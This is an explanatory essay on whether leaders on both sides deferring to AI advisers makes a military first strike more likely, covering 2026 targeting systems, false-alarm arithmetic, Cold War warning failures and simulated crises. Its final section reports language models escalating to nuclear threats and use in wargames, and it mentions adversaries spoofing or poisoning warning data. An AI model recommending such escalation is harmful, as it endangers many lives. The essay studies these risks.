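# Does Reliance on AI Advisers by Both Sides Make a Military First Strike More Likely?

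## First strikes, AI advisers and mutual deference

Armed forces use artificial intelligence to sort intelligence, identify threats and propose responses, and political leaders may come to rely on similar systems when deciding whether to go to war. Much of the public worry is about machines that fire on their own, but people may also keep the decision and simply follow the machine's advice. In a crisis, the leaders of both rival states may do so at once.

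Suppose two nuclear-armed neighbours have had a deadly clash at sea. Each moves its mobile missiles out of garrison so that a surprise attack cannot destroy them there. Each also has an AI system that analyses satellite images, radio traffic and troop reports, and that interprets the other side's dispersal as preparation to attack. Both systems predict an attack within hours and rank an immediate strike on the rival's launchers above waiting. Neither government wants a war. Either leader could ask the analysts to look again, but time seems short and the system has been right all month. Is war more likely because both leaders have such a system and tend to follow its advice?

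### Terms

A first strike can mean either the attack that opens a war or the first use of nuclear weapons in one. The two can happen weeks apart, since a war can begin with conventional bombing and go nuclear only when one side is losing.

A strike is preemptive when the attacker believes the rival is about to attack, and preventive when the attacker wants to stop the rival from becoming a greater threat later. Writers often use these words loosely. The political scientist Horowitz (2026), for example, uses both in a single paragraph of *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* for what seems to be the same pressure. The difference matters for AI advice because leaders have far longer to check a forecast of the rival's arsenal in ten years, which bears on prevention, than a warning that missiles will fly tonight, which bears on preemption.

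Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after absorbing an attack. Anna Miskelley explains in American University's *New Technology and Nuclear Risk* that an aggressor who thinks the defender lacks it has more reason to strike first. Crisis stability means that neither side gains enough from striking first to do so out of fear. War can still happen in a stable crisis, but it should happen only because a government deliberately chose it, according to Horowitz's account of the broader idea of strategic stability. The two neighbours above, by contrast, may fight even though both would prefer peace.

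Launch on warning means firing when sensors indicate an incoming attack, before it lands. A state that does this intends to retaliate, but if the sensors were wrong, it has launched a first strike.

An AI adviser is a decision-support system that assesses a situation or recommends an action but leaves the formal decision to a person. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) uses a similar definition, covering algorithms whose suggestions a human expert can accept or reject. The adviser might be a program that classifies objects on radar, or a language model, the kind of software behind chatbots, that an officer questions in ordinary English.

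Deference is acting on the adviser's recommendation without an independent judgement that could overturn it. A president who asks analysts to check the radar data, listens to the one who disagrees and then orders the recommended strike is agreeing with the adviser, not deferring to it. Outsiders would find it hard to tell the difference, because both lead to the same order. Cases where the advice was wrong provide some evidence, since a leader who checks it independently might catch the error. Mutual deference is deference by the leaders of both rival states in the same crisis.

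### Advice and automatic fire

AI can inform a decision, for instance by flagging a vehicle in a satellite image as a missile launcher. It can make recommendations by ranking targets or courses of action. It can also fire without a person deciding at the time. Deference requires a person who could have refused, so mutual deference can arise only when AI informs or recommends. Erskine and Miller (2026), in *Computer says, “war”*, make a similar distinction between decision support and automated self-defence, where a state in effect delegates the start of a war to a machine, perhaps through an automatic response to a cyberattack.

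The line between informing and recommending is thin. An estimate that the rival will attack within two hours contains no advice, but it amounts to a recommendation to strike if the leader's war plan calls for striking first when an attack is imminent.

The debate about AI and nuclear weapons has mostly been about who has the authority to fire them. Chris McGuire, who worked on nuclear arms control at the US State Department, argues in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI has to be present throughout nuclear command and early warning, where he expects great benefits, and that only the decision to use the weapons must stay with the president. A president who keeps that decision could still follow an AI's advice in making it.

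Without an AI adviser, a leader would still rely on human advisers, who also err. In 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles. The watch officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly told his superiors that it was a malfunction, not an attack. (Horowitz notes that the system did not use machine learning.) Five years later the American warship USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's Aegis combat system had correctly identified a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that output. On this account, the crew was wrong to overrule the machine, so Petrov's case alone does not show that people should generally do so.

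Whether AI advisers make a first strike more likely therefore depends on how often leaders would strike first on AI advice, compared with how often the same leaders would do so on the advice of officers who may, as Horowitz says of people in war generally, be tired, angry or undertrained. AI advice could lead to more first strikes if it produces more false alarms. It could also do so with fewer false alarms if leaders challenge it less.

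### Military use in 2026

The fullest public record concerns the Maven Smart System, a platform from the American company Palantir that combines satellite images, sensor data and intelligence reports to help commanders choose targets. According to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026), the Pentagon launched the original project in 2017 to help analysts search drone footage, and Maven can now weigh the available weapons against an observed threat and give a commander options. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said in September that the system had grown from about 50,000 users in January to more than 100,000 (Harper, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*, 2026). The Pentagon's AI chief estimated that it has replaced "six, eight, ten" older data systems (Croxton, *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app*, 2026).

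Much of that growth came with the war that the United States and Israel opened against Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces hit about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026), and 13,000 in 38 days by the Pentagon's count. The campaign also used a language model, according to unnamed Washington Post sources cited in Anews' *US used AI-powered system to identify targets in Iran* (2026). They said that Maven, working with Anthropic's model Claude, had proposed hundreds of targets before the war, with exact coordinates, and ranked them by importance. US Central Command, which ran the American campaign, has confirmed that it uses AI tools but has not named them. Its commander, Admiral Brad Cooper, promised in a video reported by DefenseScoop that "humans will always make final decisions on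 what to shoot."

Cooper's promise covers who gives the order, but not whether those people form their own judgement, and there is little public evidence on that. The rate of a thousand targets in a day, or one every 86 seconds, doesn't show how long anyone looked at a given target, because many staffs work in parallel and planners had drawn up lists beforehand. O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, quotes Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, who thinks that operators have very little time to review the intelligence behind a target. On the first day of the war, a strike hit a girls' elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. According to O'Connor, press reports attributed the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon has not released its findings, so nobody outside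 it can say how much each of these contributed.

Staff numbers may matter as much as speed. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, an American corps using Maven needed only twenty people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than two thousand in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. A smaller staff presumably leaves fewer people who could notice that something is wrong.

Other armies have comparable tools. Israel used systems called Gospel and Lavender to generate targeting recommendations in Gaza, and Ukraine uses Delta, GisArta and Kropyva to combine battlefield data and recommend actions. Kahn and colleagues, who list these systems, say early reports that Lavender's operators had only seconds to approve a strike were probably incorrect.

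Nearly all of this is advice about what to hit. The bombing of 28 February was a first strike in the sense that it opened a war, and AI helped prepare it. The published accounts do not show an AI system advising President Trump on whether to start the war.

Planning tools come somewhat closer to that choice. At its launch, the Pentagon's Thunderforge programme was meant to draft operations plans and run automated wargames that compare the risks of different courses of action (DefenseScoop, 2025). General Randall Reed, whose command moves American troops and supplies, said that AI sometimes "provides us options" and sometimes becomes "a little bit predictive" (Garland, 2026). Erskine and Miller cite reports of a tool that American contractors built with special forces to predict Taliban attacks, which is closer still to the warning in the hypothetical crisis. They call direct AI contributions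 to decisions about going to war "imminent and inevitable", though they concede that this prediction remains speculative.

In nuclear command the documented use is narrower. American early warning relies on semi-automated systems to detect and track possible launches, and human operators interpret the results, according to Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026). In 2024 the contractor Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software to filter out false missile tracks, and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for a tool to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence data. Neither project is evidence of an AI adviser in service. Scharre and Depp, revisiting in 2026 their 2024 article on AI and nuclear stability, judge that nuclear uses are "taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to planning, intelligence analysis and office work, although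 some AI is going into the cybersecurity of nuclear command. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands American nuclear forces, says his staff use AI to speed up planning, but he promised to be "very deliberate" about the nuclear weapons themselves and to keep a human in the loop (DefenseScoop, *Combatant commands generating war plans ‘faster and sooner’ with AI*, 2026).

The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* offers a more alarming reading. Drawing on contracting records and commanders' statements, it argues that AI is entering "left of launch" work, which aims to predict a missile launch and disable the missile before it flies. If so, the United States would be building the adviser that the hypothetical crisis assumes. But contracts and speeches are evidence of ambition, so for now the claim is best treated as a critic's inference about where the technology is heading.

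China's and Russia's use of AI advisers is much harder to describe. Kahn and colleagues briefly mention that both are experimenting with AI decision support in their command structures, but don't name a system. Pranay Vaddi, a former arms-control director at the US National Security Council, said on ChinaTalk alongside McGuire that how each country brings AI into its military is "obviously a well-kept secret". China agreed with the United States in November 2024 that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, but that agreement doesn't limit AI advice.

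Discussion of Russia tends to turn to Perimeter and Poseidon, neither of which is an adviser or shows that a Russian leader takes advice from AI. Perimeter dates from the Cold War. On most accounts, it would pass launch authority to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. Horowitz reports disagreement about how it worked and whether the Soviet Union ever fully deployed it. Poseidon is an uncrewed torpedo with a nuclear warhead, and Horowitz records doubts about whether it exists and how close it is to deployment. It is reasonable to suspect that Russia and China are building something like what the United States has, since both have an obvious motive to keep up, but there is little public evidence beyond that motive.

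### The kinds of evidence

There is no documented case of a crisis in which leaders on both sides deferred to AI advice. Horowitz argues more broadly that AI's effect on strategic stability cannot yet be assessed empirically, for lack of evidence, because nuclear uses of AI are at too early a stage.

The available evidence is indirect, and each kind has a weakness. The results of mathematical models depend on the error rates and payoffs that researchers assume. Researchers have also had language models play national leaders in simulated crises. Kenneth Payne of King's College London, who ran one such study, told Axios for *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* that "no one is giving a chatbot the keys to missile silos", but pointed out that models already advise human strategists. His simulations put models in command, with no human leader to persuade. Experiments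 on automation bias, the habit of relying on a machine more than its accuracy warrants, do involve human decision-makers, but they are cadets or members of the public, and the target is imaginary. The false alarms of the Cold War involved real officers and real missiles, but much older machines.

The Iran war involved both current AI and real force, but the AI was used for targeting, and accounts describe its use only on the American side. A fuller case might go unnoticed for a long time because governments deliberate about war in secret. Erskine and Miller point out this secrecy when explaining why regulators have paid so little attention to AI advice.

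## When a warning justifies striking first

Whether a leader should act on a warning of attack depends on the adviser's accuracy, how likely an attack was before the warning, and how much worse it would be to absorb the rival's attack than to strike first. Simple arithmetic connects these quantities, but the numbers used here are illustrative because nobody has measured them for a real crisis.

### The strike threshold

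One of the two neighbours in the hypothetical crisis is deciding whether to strike first. We treat its rival's intentions as fixed, although in reality they depend partly on what the rival expects this state to do. L1 is the loss the state expects if it strikes first. Much of L1 may come from retaliation by weapons that the strike misses, and the rest from the war that follows and the consequences of having started it. L2, the loss the state expects if the rival strikes first, is normally larger because the rival's strike destroys forces that could have limited the damage.

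Let p be the probability that the rival is about to attack. A leader who strikes loses L1 whether or not an attack was coming. A leader who waits loses L2 if the attack comes and nothing if it doesn't, so waiting costs p × L2 on average. Striking is the cheaper choice only when p × L2 is greater than L1, which means that p must exceed the strike threshold:

p* = L1 / L2

If L1 is 60 and L2 is 100 on some common scale of harm, the threshold is 0.6, and the leader should wait unless an attack is clearly more likely than not. If the rival has submarines that would survive and retaliate, L1 might be 95, and the leader would have to be almost certain of an attack before striking. No warning can justify striking if L1 is as large as L2. But if a surprise strike could disarm the rival and keep L1 to only 10, the threshold falls to 0.1, and a one-in-ten suspicion is enough. Crisis stability is weak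 when the threshold is so low that ordinary fear can push a leader's estimate of the chance of attack above it.

The formula considers only two options, but leaders can also disperse their forces, call the rival or wait another hour for better information. Each of these makes an immediate strike harder to justify. The formula also gives L1 a single value, though striking a rival that had no plan to attack starts a war that would not otherwise have happened. If a needless strike causes a loss of N, and one that preempts a real attack causes a loss of A, the threshold becomes N / (N + L2 − A). With N at 90, A at 60 and L2 at 100, the threshold rises from 0.6 to about 0.69.

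The formula also leaves out a reason to strike at a lower probability. A rival that doesn't attack tonight may attack next month from a stronger position, so waiting is risky even when the warning is false, which is the reasoning behind a preventive strike. The formula assumes, too, that the leader wants to minimise the state's average loss. A leader who can't bear the worst case might strike at a lower probability, while one who refuses to start a nuclear war, or who counts the other side's deaths as losses, might never strike.

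The formula is still useful because it separates the losses from the probability, p. A warning of imminent attack mainly changes p. Even a perfect adviser's warning would not justify striking a rival whose retaliation makes L1 as large as L2.

### What a warning adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives the chance that an attack is coming once the adviser has warned of one:

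P(attack given warning) = prior × h / (prior × h + (1 − prior) × f)

The prior is the probability of attack before any warning. The hit rate, h, is the probability that the adviser warns when an attack is coming. The false-alarm rate, f, is the probability that it warns and recommends a strike when no attack is coming.

Suppose that h is 0.99 and f is 0.01, which might be described as 99% accuracy, and that the prior is 0.001 on a given night. Over 100,000 such nights, the rival plans to attack on 100, and the adviser warns on 99 of those. It also warns on 999 of the 99,900 nights when no attack is coming. Only 99 of the 1,098 warnings are true, so the chance of attack after a warning is 9%. If the prior is 0.05, as it might be on the worst night of a crisis, the same adviser gives 4,950 true warnings and 950 false ones over 100,000 nights, and the chance of attack after a warning rises to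 84%.

With a threshold of 0.6, a leader who weighed the warning would wait when the prior is 0.001 and strike when it is 0.05. A leader who deferred to the warning would strike in both cases, so deference changes the decision only when the prior is 0.001. In that case, ten out of eleven of the deferential leader's strikes would hit a rival that had no plan to attack, and the state's own expected loss per night would rise from 0.1 to about 0.66.

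The deferential leader strikes needlessly about equally often in the two situations, on roughly one night in a hundred. Deference does most harm when the prior is low, because independent judgement would then have prevented these strikes. With these numbers, once the prior passes about 1.5%, the careful leader starts to behave like the deferential one and makes the same mistakes. The main protection is then a lower false-alarm rate.

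The result is very sensitive to f. The table gives the probability of attack after a warning, with h held at 0.99. All values are illustrative.

| Prior | f = 0.001 | f = 0.01 | f = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 50% | 9% | 1% |
| 0.05 | 98% | 84% | 34% |

The hit rate matters much less. With a prior of 0.05 and f at 0.01, lowering h from 0.99 to 0.90 only reduces the probability of attack after a warning from 84% to 83%.

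The prior probability of an attack and the adviser's false-alarm rate have to refer to the same period. An adviser with a 1% chance of a false alarm each night has about a 26% chance of at least one in a thirty-night crisis, if the nights are independent. Leaders could also misread the adviser's confidence. A reported "99%" may measure how closely the data match the system's model of an attack, rather than the probability that an attack is coming. But if the system has already taken political tension into account, a leader who raises the figure again because times are tense counts the same evidence twice.

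### Why the false-alarm rate is hard to know

An engineer can estimate how often a system mistakes a truck for a missile launcher by showing it thousands of trucks, but there is no such test for warnings of an imminent nuclear attack. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019), in *A Stable Nuclear Future*, point out that there is "zero actual data" on what would reliably indicate one. Analysts therefore don't know which indicators to write into a warning program's rules, and a program that learns from examples has no real attacks to learn from. They argue that such a program could at best report unusual behaviour. Horowitz (2026) adds that developers would have to train such algorithms on simulated data, which makes a hidden flaw more likely. A false-alarm rate measured in the same simulations would carry the same flaw.

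The false-alarm rate f is measured on nights without an attack, and a month of those gives only a loose upper limit on it. A statistical rule of thumb is that after n independent trials without a false alarm, one can be about 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. The leader in the hypothetical crisis, whose system had been right all month, therefore knows only that f is probably below 10%. If f is 10% and the prior is 0.05, a warning means a 34% chance of attack, well short of the threshold of 0.6. It would take about 300 quiet nights to show that f is below 1%, and more than eight years to show that it is below 0.1%.

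Even eight years of peace would be the wrong test, because in a crisis the rival moves its missiles, changes its radio habits and raises its alert level, and the adviser receives data unlike almost anything in its record. Some of those data are ambiguous in principle. Horowitz and colleagues note that a state getting ready to strike first may look much like one getting ready to fire back at an attack it fears. Sensors can track the preparations, but they can't show what leaders intend, and those leaders may not have decided yet. For these reasons, Horowitz and colleagues think decision-support systems are liable to fail in a crisis, when leaders need them.

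Deception makes the problem worse. An outsider might feed false signals to the sensors or corrupt the system's training data. The World Economic Forum's *How AI could increase the risk of nuclear war* describes workshops held by the research organisation RAND, where some AI experts suggested a subtler method, in which an adversary behaves oddly in peacetime to set false precedents. A state planning a surprise attack would presumably use such tricks to lower the hit rate, since it gains nothing by provoking a strike on itself. Deliberate false alarms seem more likely to come from a third party that wants the two rivals to fight. Horowitz mentions third parties among those who might spoof or hack an early-warning algorithm.

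The false-alarm rate also depends partly on how much evidence designers choose to require before the system issues a warning. If they require less, the system catches more real attacks but also raises more false alarms. Horowitz and colleagues argue that a state's choice depends on its second-strike capability. A government that is sure it could retaliate even after missing the first signs of an attack can require more evidence, while one that fears losing its whole arsenal will worry more about missing an attack. Citing work from 2018, they give the example of China, whose officials were then more afraid of a missed attack, while American officials were more afraid of a false alarm.

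If this argument is right, false alarms will be most common in the states that feel most vulnerable. A vulnerable state also tends to have a low strike threshold, because being hit first would do it so much damage. The states with the most false alarms would therefore also tend to be the most likely to strike in response to one. The argument is theoretical, though, and Horowitz and colleagues describe it as a tendency. They also expect that knowledge of incidents like Petrov's will discourage most nuclear states from automating their warning systems much further.

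Leaders may misjudge f even when their engineers know its approximate value. Horowitz expects trust in military AI to be too high at first, too low after the first accidents, and only later to match the systems' performance. While trust is too high, a leader would tend to underestimate f and so give too much weight to a warning.

### NORAD, 1979 and 1980

Older warning systems show how false alarms arise and who catches them. The best-known false alarms came from American and Soviet systems that reported missiles already in flight, so the danger was that one side would launch its own missiles in response to an attack that had not happened.

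On 9 November 1979, computers at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air-defence command, reported a Soviet attack with 1,400 missiles, according to the National Security Archive, a research institute. Screens at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, the headquarters for American bombers and missiles, showed the same attack. NORAD sent up ten fighters, and the aircraft from which the president would command a nuclear war took off without him. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, bomber crews boarded their planes, but six minutes after the alarm, satellite data had not confirmed any missiles.

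According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), staff had been testing software that simulated a Soviet attack, and its output somehow reached the live warning display. The Pentagon told reporters that someone had loaded a training tape by mistake, which the paper calls a distortion. NORAD's commander later admitted that nobody could reproduce the exact failure.

On 3 June 1980 there was a different kind of error. NORAD's computers routinely sent out messages giving the number of missiles detected, normally "000". That night some of the zeros became twos, and Strategic Air Command saw reports of first 2 and then 200 missiles launched from submarines. Bomber crews started their engines, but commanders went no further because the sensors showed nothing unusual. The error happened again on 6 June. The White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack*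 (1980), a memorandum written that day, records that some crews again started their engines but that officers contained the alarm at a lower level. The Pentagon blamed faulty message design and a 46-cent computer chip, although Defense Secretary Harold Brown told President Carter that NORAD could not get the suspect circuit to fail again.

In each case, people doubted the computers because independent instruments disagreed with them. Bayes' rule shows why such disagreement matters so much. Suppose again that a warning has raised the probability of attack to 84%, but a second sensor, which would detect 95% of real attacks and gives false alarms 1% of the time, stays silent. The probability then falls to about 21%. This check works only if the second sensor is independent and someone can see that it disagrees. An AI adviser that merged all the sensors into a single score could hide the disagreement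 unless its designers made sure it was displayed.

It is less clear how close the alarms came to a decision. In November 1979, Pentagon officials said that staff had "taken skeptically" the alert and that it was too minor to bring to top officials, according to NTI's *Error Alerts U.S. Forces To a False Missile Attack* (1979). But Robert Gates, later defence secretary, wrote that Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, was woken at three in the morning with a report of 250 missiles, soon corrected to 2,200. Brzezinski was convinced the United States had to hit back and was a minute away from calling the president when he heard that other warning systems showed no launches. The Archive's 2012 account dates the call that woke him to 9 November 1979, and Kimball (2019), writing for the Arms Control Association, to 3 June 1980. In either case, a senior adviser apparently treated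 the report as true for some minutes.

In October 1979 a warning system also reported a missile launched from a submarine off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) reports that William Odom, Brzezinski's military assistant, found the experience "chilling". In March 1980 Soviet forces test-fired missiles, and the range of possible paths for one of them briefly included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to Odom's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980), officers ended the emergency call after five minutes, once they had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka. Another alarm followed on 28 May.

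That makes at least six alarms in about eight months, or an alarm on roughly 2.4% of nights. This is only a rough estimate of f, because the alarms differed in seriousness and some may still be secret. If the prior probability of an attack on an ordinary night was one in 10,000 (an illustrative guess), an alarm meant about a 0.4% chance of a real attack, so the officers were right to be sceptical even before they checked the radar.

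Brown concluded that the human safeguards had worked, and told Carter that there was "no chance that any irretrievable actions would be taken" on a false alert. The political scientist Scott Sagan, whose criticism the Archive summarises, thought this was complacent. He argued that if the alarms had coincided with Soviet missile tests or a serious confrontation, officials might have been more nervous and launched bombers or done something worse. The arithmetic supports his argument. If the prior probability of attack were 0.05 instead of one in 10,000, the same alarm from the same machine would mean about a 68% chance of attack, above the illustrative threshold of 0.6. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer who studied nuclear command, thought the requirement to confirm an attack before launching had weakened once planners made launching under attack a standard option in the late 1970s.

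### Petrov, 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Soviet satellites reported one American missile launch, then four more. Petrov, the watch officer, saw the word "launch" on a red screen, and the system gave the report its highest confidence level. Sunlight probably caused the false alarm. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000), in *False alarm, nuclear danger*, worked out that the satellite, an American missile base in Montana and the sun were almost in line then, a few days after the equinox. High clouds over the base could have reflected sunlight into the satellite's infrared sensors. This explanation remains an inference, though the Soviet Union apparently began using an additional satellite the next year to watch the same missile fields from another angle.

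The designers had chosen the viewing angle to keep out stray sunlight, but they had not foreseen this alignment. The satellites had joined the command system only that year, and a test programme could have run for months without meeting the conditions that set off the alarm.

Petrov had several reasons to doubt the warning. He believed an American attack would be massive and, as Forden and colleagues put it, decided that nobody starts a war with five missiles. In terms of Bayes' rule, the relevant hit rate was the chance that a real attack would begin with five missiles. If that chance was one in a hundred, and a false alarm of that kind was equally likely, the warning should not have changed his mind. He also knew the warning system well. According to Russia Matters, he was a software engineer who spent most of his time refining its programs.

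According to Physics Today and other accounts, ground radar showed nothing either. That was weaker evidence against an attack than it sounds, because radar could not detect incoming missiles until minutes after the satellites did. Petrov told his superiors that the alarm was false, though he later said the odds of a real attack had been 50-50.

Horowitz and colleagues draw a lesson from how the warning was displayed. The satellites had measured a flash of light, but the screen showed "launch". Showing "flash" would have left the interpretation to the officer and made blind trust less likely, but it would have added a step when time was short. An AI adviser that recommends a strike adds much more interpretation to the measurement than the Soviet screen did.

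Horowitz writes that war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine. Specialists on Soviet nuclear forces dispute this. They point out that the Soviet Union then planned to absorb an attack before retaliating, and that at least three higher command centres would have judged the alarm. They say the General Staff would at most have responded to satellite data by issuing a preliminary order that made retaliation possible, and that nobody would have fired until nuclear weapons had exploded on Soviet soil. Forden and colleagues say that the launch arrangements of the time are unclear, and that the warning may have gone to the General Staff automatically.

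If the sceptics are right, Petrov's judgement was sound but was not the last safeguard against a launch. A mistake like this could have caused a first strike only if it had gone uncorrected at every level up to the leader and the state had been willing to fire on a warning alone.

### RYaN, 1981 to 1989

The Soviet project most like the AI adviser in the hypothetical crisis was RYaN, named from the Russian for "nuclear missile attack". It was meant to predict an attack before anyone launched a missile. In 1981 the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, began collecting signs that the West was preparing a nuclear first strike. Its chairman, Yuri Andropov, made "not to miss" such preparations the main objective, according to a speech published by the National Security Archive (2018).

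Much of what is known comes from the files of the Stasi, the East German security ministry. *Forecasting Nuclear War*, by Schaefer, Jones and Fischer, describes these files. By 1986 the catalogue had grown to 292 indicators. Agents watched military bases and the White House car park, and a 1983 order to the KGB's London office included checking blood bank stocks. The KGB set aside 300 posts for the work.

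According to a 1990 American intelligence review quoted in Business Insider's *In the mid-1980s, the Soviet Union had a computer program*, the Soviets were also "highly dependent" during the war scare on a computer model with more than 40,000 weighted elements. Horowitz and colleagues, drawing on the same review, say the program was meant to identify when Soviet leaders would have to strike to stop the United States from gaining decisive superiority. They call such a strike preemptive, though a strike with that aim would be preventive.

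The project's main weakness was the reports it received. Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer who spied for Britain, said that officers abroad had to send alarming information to Moscow even when they doubted it. Moscow was alarmed by the reports and asked for more. Horowitz and colleagues describe the same loop with the computer, in which intelligence officers supplied information that fitted their leaders' fears and the output then confirmed those fears. They suggest that Soviet leaders, many of them trained as engineers, may have found a numerical result especially convincing.

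Leaders' fear raised both the prior and the false-alarm rate, f. Suppose that pressure to report had pushed f up to 0.5. With a prior of 0.05 and h at 0.99, a warning would then mean only about a 9% chance of attack. A leader who still believed that f was 0.01 would put the chance at about 84%. An AI adviser fed with reports from frightened officials would have the same problem, however good its software.

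People inside the RYAN project had doubts about it. In August 1984, Lev Shapkin, a KGB general, discussed it with the Stasi's foreign intelligence service in East Berlin. *Stasi Note on Meeting with KGB Experts on the RYAN Problem* (Wolf, 1984) records his warning that the sheer number of Western measures and indicators could mislead them. He also saw that a real attack might not trigger many of the indicators, because about a third of NATO's nuclear forces were always at high readiness. Both the false-alarm rate and the hit rate were therefore in question. He proposed listing only the preparations an attack would require and looking for evidence of a political decision.

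Schaefer and colleagues infer that Shapkin and Markus Wolf, who headed the East German service, feared that a false warning could lead Soviet forces to strike first. Their inference is plausible, but Wolf's note does not mention such a strike.

It is also uncertain how much the computer mattered. The American review's claim of high dependence is hard to reconcile with the Stasi files, which show that the KGB was still revising its plans in 1984 to obtain reliable technology. Schaefer and colleagues call the system primitive. There may have been more than one system, since Gordievsky also spoke of a large model at the defence ministry.

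The larger dispute is about November 1983, when NATO practised the release of nuclear weapons in an exercise called Able Archer 83. Some historians regard those days as the most dangerous of the Cold War after the Cuban missile crisis, and others consider them much less dangerous. According to The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015), the American review concluded that the United States might have put relations "on a hair trigger". Sceptics have long suspected that Moscow was exaggerating its fear for political effect. Jones (2013), in *The 1983 War Scare*, finds evidence of both real fear and posturing, and the National Security Archive says that senior Soviet figures feared a Western first strike "to varying degrees".

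The Soviet Union did not strike, so RYaN is not an example of a leader acting on a machine's false warning. It is better evidence of how a warning system can increase the fear that led to its creation. When Schaefer and colleagues published the Stasi files, no RYaN report from November 1983 had been found. Without one, historians cannot say whether the people running RYaN mistook the Able Archer exercise for a real attack.

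## What language models recommend in simulated crises

An adviser's false-alarm rate, f, combines two mistakes: concluding that an attack is coming when it isn't, and recommending a strike in response. NORAD's computers could make only the first mistake, but a language model can make both. Researchers have mostly studied the second, by giving a model a written account of a crisis and recording which action it chooses. The results are little help in estimating f, but they show how readily a model recommends force after reading an alarming briefing. A leader who defers to the model replaces their own threshold for striking with the one implied by its answers.

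### The wargames of 2024

Two papers from 2024 shaped the debate, and Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues summarise both in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026). Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had models play wargames among invented countries. Most models escalated (raised the level of force), suddenly and with no reliable pattern, and some entered arms races that in rare cases ended in nuclear use. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China that offered no nuclear options. The models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their answers shifted when the scenario changed.

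Later researchers found the same instability when they tested newer models, often repeating the same question many times and in some cases naming real countries. But the answers depend so heavily on the model and the test's setup that "language models lean towards force" is now too simple a summary.

### Models as national leaders

Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. In every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted the rival's next move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the announced one. Both sides moved at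 the same time, so neither could see the other's action before choosing its own.

The models chose from 30 actions, each with a name and a short description. Payne also gave every action a number, which the models did not see. Complete surrender is −95 and a return to pre-crisis positions is 0. At 125, a government announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. At 450 it fires one tactical (battlefield) nuclear weapon at a military target, and at 725 it fires several. The next two steps are threats, one against major cities at 850 and a final warning at 950. At 1000 it attacks the rival's capital and population centres.

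Each model played 12 sides in games against the other models and both sides of one game against itself. The table gives the share of these 14 sides that reached a given level.

| Model | 125 or higher | 450 or higher | 850 or higher | 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Claude regularly escalated to the threat against cities but never went further. Of the three all-out attacks, only Gemini's was deliberate. The other two came from games in which GPT-5.2 had chosen 950 and 725 on the escalation scale. Payne had built in random accidents that push an action up the scale by one to three steps, and these raised both choices to 1000, an all-out attack. Some of the paper's footnotes still describe GPT-5.2 as choosing all-out war.

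No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list, even when it was losing. Payne finds this "somewhat alarming". He suggests that training may have left models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler possible explanation is that the game's rules discouraged concessions. In each turn, the side that took the more forceful action generally gained territory, in proportion to the gap between the two actions, so a side that made concessions would usually have lost territory. A lead of five points won the game. An attack on the rival's cities could also win outright, unless both sides launched one in the same turn. The models weren't given these numbers, but they were shown how each turn changed the territory they held.

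The briefings also encouraged escalation. All seven scenarios described severe consequences for inaction or defeat, and in one of them Payne told the models that backing down would cause allies to defect. He also gave each leader a personality. One was unpredictable, fond of dramatic gestures and tolerant of risk. When Gemini played that leader, it described its style as "intuitive with bravado", a phrase taken almost word for word from the profile. Payne nicknames Gemini "The Madman", but some of that behavior came from the instructions he gave it.

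Payne anticipates the objection that he primed the models. He replies that each model played both leaders and that the models behaved very differently on identical briefings, so the briefings can't have determined the outcome. This is a good defence of the differences between the models but a weaker one of the overall level of escalation, because the same briefings could have made all three models escalate more, by different amounts. Only games with a neutral briefing and a different scoring rule could settle whether they did.

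### What the 95% counts

Press accounts of the study have given 95% as the rate of nuclear signalling, of nuclear threats and of nuclear use. The confusion starts in the paper, which uses the figure for two different things. Payne first reports that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling, which covers alerts, posturing and demonstrations, in 95% of games, and later that tactical nuclear weapons were used in 95% of games. Each figure presumably means 20 of the 21 games.

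The second figure counts every action numbered 450 or higher, including the threats at 850 and 950, in which nobody fires anything. In its game against itself, Claude chose 850 and explained that this meant "staying below actual nuclear use". The share of games in which a side used a nuclear weapon could therefore be lower than 95%. Payne mentions three times that a side threatened a strategic strike when no one had yet used a nuclear weapon. If those were three separate games and no nuclear use followed in any of them, the share would be 17 of 21, or 81%.

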